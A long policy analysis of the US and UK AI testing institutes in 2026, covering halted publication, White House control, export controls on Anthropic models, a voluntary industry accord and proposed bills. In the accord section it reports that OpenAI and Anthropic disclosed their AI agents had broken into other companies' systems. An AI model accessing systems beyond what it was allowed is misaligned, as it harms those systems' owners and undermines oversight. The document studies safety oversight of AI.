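There are plausible reasons to keep some of this testing secret. Publishing a detailed report on a model that can break into computer systems shows attackers which model to use and which kinds of task it does well. If testers have found a way around a model's safeguards, publishing the method before the developer has fixed the problem helps anyone who wants to misuse it. Tests with the security agencies may also draw on classified knowledge about foreign hackers or weapons. Some people outside the administration also think part of this work needs secrecy. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants the government to review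 powerful models before release, said in November that private testers lacked the security clearances to take the government's place.

These reasons justify delaying some reports and cutting passages from others, but they are a weaker case for stopping all reports. The centre's 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking included mathematics scores and measures of Chinese censorship, which would be of little use to a hacker. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment published its missile defence study and withheld only the classified part.

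The halt was also hard to reconcile with Trump's AI Action Plan, which required the centre to publish its evaluations of Chinese models. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which SAN described as the country's most advanced publicly available model, while officials were debating whether to restrict such systems. A public evaluation would have helped those officials, as well as American companies considering a switch to cheaper Chinese models. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

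Officials had tied the halt to carrying out the order, which made it sound temporary, but by November it had lasted about five months. If a temporary restriction has no end date, an agency can keep it in place indefinitely without having to defend a decision to make it permanent.

Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press mentions no answer, and the White House did not respond to the news agency's specific questions about the centre. With a legal right to publish, the centre could have pointed to its statute in June, but it had only its past practice, which its staff were in no position to insist on.

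Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January, when they may raise these questions again with more force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and ties between the White House and industry. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked that the party would need to "plant new forests" to print its subpoenas. Committees could use subpoenas to obtain the unpublished assessments, or at least the instructions to withhold them.

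That would help outsiders find out what happened, but it could make the centre's staff witnesses in a fight between a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. Democrats would have less reason to fund the centre if they came to see it as an arm of Trump's White House, and the administration may trust the staff less if they give damaging evidence.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Less than two weeks after the executive order of 2 June, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Citing national security, his department told the company to end foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. The dispute made the models completely unavailable for a time. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could later affect other developers. The order had ruled out licensing under its own framework,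 but the Commerce Department could use other powers.

The centre housed the government's experts on dangerous models, but it seems to have had little part in its own department's decision about two of them. According to Transformer, Fall received a briefing on the technical capabilities at issue, and his staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that these evaluations "seem to have had little influence over what actually happened".

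The names of the people involved support that conclusion. Transformer cites Politico's list of the officials who took part in the first discussions of the response. The list includes Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the under secretary in charge of export controls and three White House aides, but not Fall, who held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Later, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

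Amazon had an easier route to the decision-makers than the centre did. When it had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, its point of contact was Bessent, a cabinet member who did not oversee AI testing. The centre's results had to compete with advice from officials who outranked its director.

This evidence has limits. Test results alone cannot settle whether to restrict an export, so a secretary can read them carefully and still decide on other grounds, such as relations with allies, the cost to the company and how soon rivals will have similar models. The centre's results may also have mattered in ways that officials did not describe to reporters. Since the centre published nothing, outsiders cannot compare its findings with the decision to see whether Lutnick followed, exaggerated or ignored them.

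Transformer found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the administration delayed and then approved with the centre only marginally involved in the discussion. It also looked at the safety documents that developers publish for their models. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have passed on findings that the companies kept private, but outsiders can see almost no evidence of its work on the year's most important American models.

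Nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to act on the centre's findings. Congress could also ignore the options the Office of Technology Assessment gave it, but the Office could publish, so a politician who ignored its work might have to explain why. The centre lost that leverage in the same month as the dispute over Anthropic's models.

### A new name, a voluntary accord and a task force

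In September Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and agencies changed their labels to match. NIST renamed its AI page, which it last revised on 30 September, and the National Science Foundation now describes itself as a major funder of "SI research". By mid-October Reuters was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This second renaming was part of the wider change and probably had little to do with anything the centre had done.

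On 29 September, Trump reached an accord with leading AI companies that is relevant to the institute's work. The companies agreed to voluntary standards and to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. They also promised to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing".

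On 3 December administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from getting into other systems unexpectedly.
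- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

Under these steps, the company's staff, an auditor it hires and members of its board do the checking. The listed milestones include no task for the centre, although its 2025 tests of DeepSeek's agents covered behaviour close to what the companies have promised to prevent.

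Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders. One possible role is checking the private evaluators. The centre does not depend on fees from the companies it examines, whereas a developer can limit a private evaluator's access or replace it. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance with the accord, so it could still give the centre that job.

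On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which now runs the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The force was to report directly to Trump and Wiles, and its main purpose is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI.

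That purpose, like the mission Lutnick gave the centre in 2025, is hard to reconcile with evidence that an American model is unsafe. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", but he has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks. Sacks, who resisted the June order, sits on that council.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that often opposes the administration, sees Clayton's and Michael's appointments as part of an effort to treat model safety as a national security issue. He argues that this makes secrecy and executive discretion look natural, and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The British and American institutes had both narrowed their work towards security before 2026, so the appointments continued a trend.

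### Who the staff report to

On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) summarises the report. The three officials, whom the report did not name, would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

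The Associated Press reported a looser arrangement on 8 November, citing two former government officials who said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to avoid trouble for current staff. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department could be reached immediately about the October report, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions on the subject.

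The accounts may describe one plan at two stages, or an official move that became an informal one. They agree on the direction, and The Information's White House source confirmed the plan and gave a reason for it. The basic claim is therefore fairly credible, though most of the details come from unnamed sources.

The informality matters because the centre still appears in the Commerce Department's structure while someone elsewhere gives it directions. Raman is formally responsible for the centre, but he may not know about every conversation between his staff and the White House, so a congressional committee that called him to testify might not learn about them either. If the president instead moved the centre into the White House by a published order, Congress and the public could see who was in charge and ask that person about its reports.

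#### The case for being close

The White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions about AI were made. The dispute over Anthropic's models gives this some support. If the centre's staff had sat near Cairncross or Wiles in June, they might have explained their results before the decision instead of holding technical meetings afterwards.

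The White House could also use their expertise in testing models and explaining what the models do. Axios reported in June that Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave, further reducing the administration's technical knowledge. Senators had questioned Cairncross's lack of cyber experience before they confirmed him. Some observers told the Associated Press that proximity to the White House could bring more prominence and perhaps more money to the centre, whose budget is only $10 million a year.

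So far there is little sign of either benefit. If the Commerce official's timing is right, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross in April to help run the centre. The halt to publication and the dispute over Anthropic followed in June. The two men may not have taken up the invitation at once, but the centre was still left out of the main decision despite greater White House involvement. Its regular budget also did not change.

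Closeness to a particular official can also end quickly. Less than two weeks after the Associated Press report, the administration announced that Cairncross was leaving. A person familiar with the change said Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal reprint. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer and a former corporate cyber executive, will succeed him. By the time of the announcement, Stephen Miller had replaced Wiles as chief of staff.

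Davies might understand the centre's work better than Cairncross did and could lift the halt, but she might also prefer to rely on the Pentagon's testers. The centre has no statute or published agreement that would stay in force when officials change, so its staff have to wait for her decision.

#### The fear of altered findings

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might have the centre's findings changed or toned down to please the technology industry. As of early December 2026, nobody has documented a case of this. Neither the Associated Press nor later reports on Cairncross's departure and the accord identify a finding that an official rewrote or a staff member who claims to have been told to change one.

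That would be more reassuring if the centre still published its assessments. When the Office of Technology Assessment came under pressure to withdraw its 1984 missile defence paper, readers already had the paper and would have noticed its disappearance. If an official had softened one of the centre's assessments in September 2026, only the staff, the developer and any officials who had seen the draft could have noticed.

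Once publication has stopped, anyone who wants to avoid an awkward finding can keep it inside the government instead of changing it. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worried that results would be "altered or muted", and the centre's public work as a whole has already been muted, whatever the motive.

Staff may also have become more cautious without being told to. They saw a director lose his job in April, and in June they lost the right to publish. This could reasonably have influenced which American model they chose to test next, or how strongly they worded a warning. There is no direct evidence of this either, and it would be very hard to find. But the centre's technical staff had a good reputation in Washington, and many could presumably earn more at the companies they test, so those who stay may be harder to intimidate than most.

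The centre could make the critics' fear easier to check by publishing a list of the models it has tested, with dates but no results, and releasing the reports later. The list would reveal little to an attacker but would let a congressional committee ask for a particular report and compare it with the draft.

### OpenAI as a defender

OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, was its most visible supporter in 2026. In June, as the White House was restricting the centre's public work, OpenAI published a policy blueprint in which it called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had good relationships with leading developers. OpenAI also made its case directly to administration officials, and by August it had asked policymakers for more money for the centre.

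OpenAI had commercial reasons to do this. AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might worry that security officials would judge a model too risky and slow its release. If the government is going to examine models anyway, a developer may prefer a civilian office it has worked with since 2024, under an agreement it can leave, to an unfamiliar intelligence agency. A good result from a government tester could also reassure customers.

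OpenAI's motives may be mixed, but its argument could be right even if it is self-interested. The company has seen the centre's work first-hand, so its praise for the testers is some evidence of their skill. Transformer independently described them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. A developer might also want competent testing because a serious accident at one company could lead to harsh rules for all developers.

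OpenAI's support gives the centre a powerful ally, which the Office of Technology Assessment lacked. But it also means the centre, which already needed industry for access to models, now needs it for political backing too. A director preparing a damaging report on an OpenAI model would have to consider that the company might withdraw both.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI has made its support for the centre conditional, but the centre has given it little reason to. The centre's 2025 reports used OpenAI's models mainly as a standard for judging Chinese ones, and it has published no assessments since June 2026. A company's commitment to a government tester becomes clearer after the tester has publicly embarrassed it, and the centre has not yet done that to OpenAI.

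OpenAI's lobbying does not seem to have achieved much, either. The halt continued, the regular budget stayed flat and the permanent director's post remained empty. This weakens the idea that the company secretly controls the centre. The White House could overrule both the centre and OpenAI, and in 2026 it had more influence than the company over what the centre could tell the public.

Much depends on which company is involved. Anthropic had also worked with the centre since 2024, but Burns reportedly lost his post because he had once worked for the company. The centre is in an uncomfortable position because it relies on developers for models and much of its expertise, while the White House decides which ties to developers are acceptable and can change its mind when it falls out with one of them.

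## Bills and proposals to protect the US institute

Members of Congress have been trying to put the US institute into law since 2024. That year the House Science Committee approved a bill for a statutory centre on AI reliability, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the bill. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, and MeriTalk reports that two Democrats and two Republicans reintroduced it in February 2026. Neither bill has become law.

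After the White House's interventions in 2026, a useful statute would have to do more than confirm that the institute exists. Of the four main House proposals that year, two would write the institute into law, and the other two would give important powers over AI models to somebody else.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 18 June with three other Republicans and a Democrat. The fullest version is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June. The committee amended that text again before approving the bill three days later, so the approved version may differ in places.

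The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days. It does not specify what would happen to the existing institute's staff or its agreements with developers, though the Secretary would presumably convert the institute rather than build a second one. The centre would have to evaluate AI systems from American developers as well as from foreign adversaries, so a later Secretary could not end the American tests simply by announcing it. Its listed duties do not include serving as industry's main contact or resisting foreign regulation, two tasks that Lutnick assigned in 2025. But the centre would have to support American leadership in AI, so it would keep a promotional role alongside its testing.

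The Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The Secretary would have three months to appoint the first director but no deadline for replacing one who left.

The director "may" publish evaluations when he or she thinks it appropriate. NIST's usual internal review would apply as far as the director considered it practicable. This would be a modest improvement, because a director could cite the law if a White House official ordered a halt like the one in June 2026. But the law would not require the director to publish anything, and the Secretary could choose a director who preferred not to.

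Another clause, which could matter more, would keep information that a company provides for the centre's work from becoming public without the company's consent. It is unclear whether this covers results that the centre's staff produce from a model the company lends them. If it does, American developers could veto reports on their models, while Chinese developers who publish their models' weights could not. The law would then make permanent the imbalance between the two in the centre's 2025 reports.

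The same clause would bar any government from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. Companies would therefore be more willing to share models with the centre. But the centre would be less relevant when officials decide whether to restrict a model, a problem it already had in the dispute over Anthropic's models.

The bill would also give the director the right to take part in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Had this been law in June 2026, Chris Fall could have cited it when officials discussed Anthropic without him, although officials who wanted to avoid him could still have talked informally.

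Testing would stay voluntary under the bill, which would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what the institute receives now. Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" in committee, according to Roll Call. He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap of 15 on the specialists the Secretary could hire outside normal pay rules. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher budget.

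The whole section would expire five years after enactment, and the centre would then need a new law to survive. One chamber or the president could easily block that law, and the centre's director would have reason to avoid quarrels as the date approached. An expiry date is not necessarily harmful, however, since the German parliament has renewed its assessment office's five-year contracts with support from every party.

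### The draft Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger draft on 4 June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* puts it at nearly 270 pages. The draft would give the institute $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, five times the amount in H.R. 9363.

The draft bill would also give the institute power over other testers. Under the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, large developers would have to hire private auditors known as independent verification organisations. The institute would license these auditors, receive their reports, and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents to the institute.

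Authority to license auditors might protect the institute better than a larger budget. In 1995 even budget-cutters supported the Congressional Budget Office because its role was written into law. If developers could not meet their legal duties without auditors the institute had licensed, closing it would cause trouble for companies and for Congress. But the institute would become a regulator of sorts, so companies might be more guarded with its staff, and firms that wanted a licence would have a reason to lobby whoever appointed the director.

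The Secretary would appoint that director. The summary does not mention a fixed term, a right to publish or a board, but it does include a power to charge fees to auditors and large developers. Compulsory fees are safer than donations because a company that dislikes a report cannot withhold them. They still give the industry a reason to press Congress for lower fees and a smaller institute. In a year without an appropriation, the fees would help only if the law let the institute spend them anyway.

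### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of their draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, keeps the licensed auditors but does not mention the institute. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, would license the auditors, write the rules and receive the incident reports. The institute therefore lost its proposed licensing role between June and July. The under secretary could still ask the institute for help or build a separate staff that made it redundant.

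Private auditors would gain rights that the institute has never had. The rules would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to give their auditors timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. Each auditor would report at least every six months, sending the report to the under secretary and the company at the same time so that the company could not negotiate a milder version before the government saw it. The company would then have to publish the report within 30 days, and the under secretary could review any redaction officials thought too broad.

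The bill would also let the Secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", after consulting the under secretary but without needing that officer's agreement. A final order would require written reasons and, if the Secretary had published testing methods relevant to the danger, a technical assessment using those methods. Congress would receive any such assessment within three days of the order. Even the president would have to use this procedure to restrict a model on those grounds.

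These rules might have forced the Commerce Department to show its evidence when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June. But the department cited national security and could have argued that it was acting on grounds other than imminent catastrophe. The bill also would not require the Secretary to ask the institute for the technical assessment.

### Model reviews at the National Security Agency

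Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, access to powerful models before releasing or substantially changing them. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

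This is the only one of the four proposals that would require developers to give government testers access to their models. It would give that power to an agency with more money and more security clearances than the institute, and MeriTalk mentions no role for the institute. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Pentagon, the NSA and other officials.

An intelligence agency can study classified threats more easily than NIST can, but it may publish less because it isn't used to publishing and has good legal grounds for refusing. The Pentagon was also in open conflict with Anthropic in 2026, and under the bill a Pentagon agency would make recommendations that could delay Anthropic's next model. The deadline would limit how long the agency could stall, but an understaffed agency that missed the deadline would let dangerous models through.

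H.R. 9363 is more cautious about where the institute sits. It would allow, but not require, the Secretary to study whether the centre should move to another agency within the Commerce Department or become a separate agency there. The study would not cover moves to other departments. Becoming a separate agency would free the centre from NIST's duty to promote American industry and give its director more seniority. But it would also remove a layer between the director and the Secretary, who has caused more trouble for the institute than NIST has.

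In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for the institute to develop compulsory requirements and for Congress to create a separate Commerce office to enforce them, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Companies that failed a review would lose access to government contracts. Separate enforcement would let the institute's staff concentrate on measurement, but developers would know that a bad result could lose them contracts, so their relationship with the institute would still change. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants the work to stay at NIST, which would lead a process for testing and verifying models.

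### What none of the bills provides

The table compares the four proposals on the most important protections. The entries for the Great American AI Act come from its sponsors' summary, and those for the American AI Security Act from MeriTalk's account.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for the institute | Yes, for five years | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
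| Head protected from dismissal | No | Not mentioned | No, for the new under secretary | Not mentioned |
| Right to publish | Director may publish | Not mentioned | Companies must publish auditors' reports | Not mentioned |
| Compulsory access to models | No | For private auditors | For private auditors | For the NSA |
| Board with members from both parties | No | Not mentioned | No | Not mentioned |
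| Money authorised per year | $20 million | $100 million, plus fees | Registration fees only | Not mentioned |

No known proposal would give the institute a head whom the Secretary cannot dismiss at will, a bipartisan governing board, its own legal right to examine models, or guaranteed funding.

Sponsors may have left out some of these on purpose, because a director with a protected term and a duty to publish could embarrass any administration, and that would make a bill harder to get signed. A clause protecting the institute's director might also face a legal challenge. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a proposal for private auditing, argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss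 a member of the Federal Trade Commission, but the director of a small unit inside a department is in a different position from a commissioner.

The president would have no power of dismissal over a body inside Congress, like the old Office of Technology Assessment, but that body would be more exposed to Congress's budget votes.

### What a statute would stop

Supporters of H.R. 9363 can fairly claim that it would protect the institute from a Commerce Secretary. Had the bill been in force in 2025, Lutnick would have needed Congress to amend it before he could abolish the institute, move it out of NIST or end its tests of American models. The bill would also fix the institute's name, which would have prevented its second renaming in 2026.

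A Secretary could still redirect the work to some extent. The centre's duties apply mainly to "covered" AI systems, and NIST's head, acting through the director, would define that term in coordination with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency. A narrow definition could leave awkward models or harms outside the centre's main duties. The director could add other systems but would not have to.

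Congress could also leave the law in place and provide no money, as it did to the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. H.R. 9363 authorises $20 million but does not appropriate it. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would require NIST to establish the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on the legislative site Bill Sponsor.

A vacancy would be just as hard to prevent, because the Secretary could leave an acting head in charge indefinitely after the first director left. The bill also would not prevent another removal like Collin Burns's. White House officials could keep asking staff to report to them informally, and the bill might even make this look more normal, since it encourages direct contact between the director and the National Security Council.

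Under the bill, publication would depend on the people in charge. A determined director could publish reports until the Secretary dismissed him or her, and the dismissal would at least be public. A more compliant director could withhold every report by declaring publication inappropriate, or could send reports through NIST's review, for which the bill sets no time limit, without pressing for a decision.

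The Secretary would also have to send Congress a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages, and on new AI capabilities that might affect national security. The report would give committees a regular occasion to ask why an evaluation had not appeared. But the Secretary would write it, and it would not have to list the models the centre had tested.

H.R. 9363 would probably help most against sudden, open changes. Most of the pressure in 2026 was less visible, and the bill would have stopped little of it.

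### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, starts from a different problem, which is that developers mostly test their own models or pick the outside firms that do. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves that choice with them. The FRONTIER Act would add licences for auditors and conflict-of-interest rules, but each developer would still choose its auditor from the licensed firms.

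The Federation compares this with other industries. Car buyers do not rely on the manufacturer's own crash tests, and public companies must have accredited outsiders check their accounts. The Federation proposes a federal Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee auditing firms, holding them to minimum standards. Developers who opted in would fund the system through fees, and the clearinghouse would assign the auditor for each audit.

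Neutral assignment is the most useful part. A firm that published a harsh report would not have to win its next job from the company it had criticised. New firms could also get work without already knowing the developers. With several accredited firms, an official could not suppress a finding by taking control of a single testing office.

The clearinghouse's weak point is that its fees are opt-in. A developer that expected a bad audit could stay out, and if one or two of the largest left, the others would have to pay more or the clearinghouse would have to shrink. Companies could together threaten to leave, even if none could choose its auditor. Compulsory participation would solve this but would require a law closer to the FRONTIER Act.

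The Federation also expects partisan influence on federal agencies to grow, which is a reason to have private firms do the audits. But its clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and an administration that controlled it could withdraw a critical firm's accreditation or send a developer it disliked to the harshest auditors. The clearinghouse would need the same protections as the institute, including job security for its head and published rules for assigning audits.

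The Federation's plan could include a check proposed in the FRONTIER Act, a yearly Government Accountability Office report on whether the licensed auditors are independent of the AI industry (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9363 had got furthest. A committee approved it 29 to 0, but Modern Action's record from August shows no vote in the full House. The Great American AI Act remained a draft. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported in June that many observers did not expect it to pass, because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. The FRONTIER Act was pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and the American AI Security Act went to two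 committees in November. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that this Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027.

Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to choose committee chairs and schedule votes, but short of the 60 senators usually needed to end debate and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A law on the institute will therefore need Republican support and probably President Trump's signature. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the parties have openings for agreement, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

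The new majorities make hearings and larger budget proposals more likely, and also make it easier for the institute to become a Democratic cause. Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The original bill would block states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risks from AI, while the new version would override only weaker state rules. Many Republicans want a single national standard, so this change could lose the bill some Republican support.

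Losing Obernolte would particularly affect the institute because he sponsored the bills to establish it in both 2024 and 2026. Supporters could reduce the risk by keeping H.R. 9363 separate from the argument over state laws. The bill may be easier to sign than a larger one because it is small and passed committee unanimously, but its small size also limits how much it protects the institute.

Democrats disagree about which body should do the work. The House Democratic commission on AI criticised the Great American AI Act as inadequate (McGuireWoods, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026), and Gottheimer, one of the commission's chairs, has since proposed giving the work to the NSA. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent AI safety agency. Committee interests add to the division. The Science Committee approved the institute's bill, while the Intelligence Committee shares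 jurisdiction over the bill that favours the NSA. Some incoming chairs have lobbied against a single select committee on AI because it would take subjects away from them.

A new House caucus on AI safety could give the institute some of the defenders that the Office of Technology Assessment lacked. Two Democrats and a Republican chair the caucus, which has more than two dozen members. They plan to help write AI bills and to advise Congress after serious incidents. They will need technical evidence for this work, which the institute could supply if the White House allowed it to share its findings.

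## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute has far more money than its American counterpart, and it kept publishing findings about American models after the White House stopped the US institute from doing so. But its legal position is no stronger. Ministers set it up without an act of Parliament, a minister changed its name and focus in 2025, and a new prime minister moved it to another department in 2026. The institute also depends on foreign companies voluntarily giving it access to their models, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of these companies to withhold their newest models.

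### From a taskforce to the Cabinet Office

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later told the New York Times, in a profile of the institute that The Indian Express republished in May 2026, that the pace of AI development had been "surprising even to them". His government put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Hogarth spoke for the taskforce that September at a hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models* (2023).

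Sunak announced the institute in a speech on 26 October 2023, which Computer Weekly covered in *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. He pointed out that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety. He also said he would not rush to regulate, and asked how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The institute took over the taskforce's work and kept Hogarth as chair. It was partly a substitute for legislation, which helps explain why it has no statutory basis.

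The institute was first part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham, who became Labour prime minister in July 2026, broke up that department the same month. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. The government announced the move openly, so the public knows that Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, is responsible for the institute. In the United States, by contrast, unnamed sources revealed the plan to have the US institute's senior staff report to the White House.

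The new placement has drawbacks. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop objected that Narayan's responsibilities are now split between two departments. The Cabinet Office also leads AI adoption across the civil service. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model that civil servants were already using, its own department would have to slow down one of the prime minister's programmes. The US institute has a similar problem inside NIST.

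The institute answers to ministers, unlike Parliament's own science office, and members of Parliament have had trouble meeting its staff. On 7 September 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that a meeting request from July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when members would be away. The break-up of DSIT may explain some of the delay, but a committee with a statutory right to information would not have had to wait until the institute was available.

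### A law that has not come

Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The promise was about the companies, but such a law would have been the obvious place to give the institute duties and powers. The article suggested making the institute the regulator and complained that the government had not introduced a bill more than a year after the election.

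Ministers have avoided committing themselves on whether to give the institute statutory powers. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to do so, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the department that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. When a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions that October, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that the institute was committed to "rigorous, scientific research".

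The Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research group, called in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group praised the AI Security Institute's technical skill but described it as cut off from regulatory action. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. At the end of November, Burnham was still asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the AI Security Institute's help, without imposing any legal requirement.

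The institute has done better politically than its legal position would suggest. A Conservative prime minister founded it, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it and given it more to do. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised AI in Parliament that September, Burnham invited members "on all sides of the House" to join the discussion, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Like the German parliament's assessment office, the institute has supporters on both sides. A change of governing party has caused it less trouble than it caused its American counterpart.

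### Money and staff

Published figures for the institute's money range from £66 million to £360 million because they cover different periods.

Mint gives the institute's annual budget as about £66 million, and two comparisons with the United States support this. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report from WSOC-TV, puts the US institute's $10 million a year at about an eighth of the British budget. That implies about £60 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times profile. Transformer gives the British budget as almost six times the American one, but it counts $15 million for the US institute because it includes half of a one-off technology loan. Its figures imply just under £68 million.

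Mint also reports that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025. This would pay for more than three and a half years at £66 million a year, so it is almost certainly a multi-year allocation. The New York Times total of £360 million must also include money for future years, because the institute was only two and a half years old when the profile appeared. The taskforce's £100 million and the 2025 allocation probably account for £340 million of that total.

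In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Adding this to the £240 million gives £360 million, the same total the New York Times published, but this must be a coincidence because the newspaper published its figure five months earlier. The Treasury did not say what period the new money covers, although it did for a smaller grant to a separate institute on the economics of AI. If the £120 million covers three years, it will raise the yearly budget by about 60%.

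| Amount | What it is | Period |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Money for the taskforce | Announced in 2023, before the institute opened |
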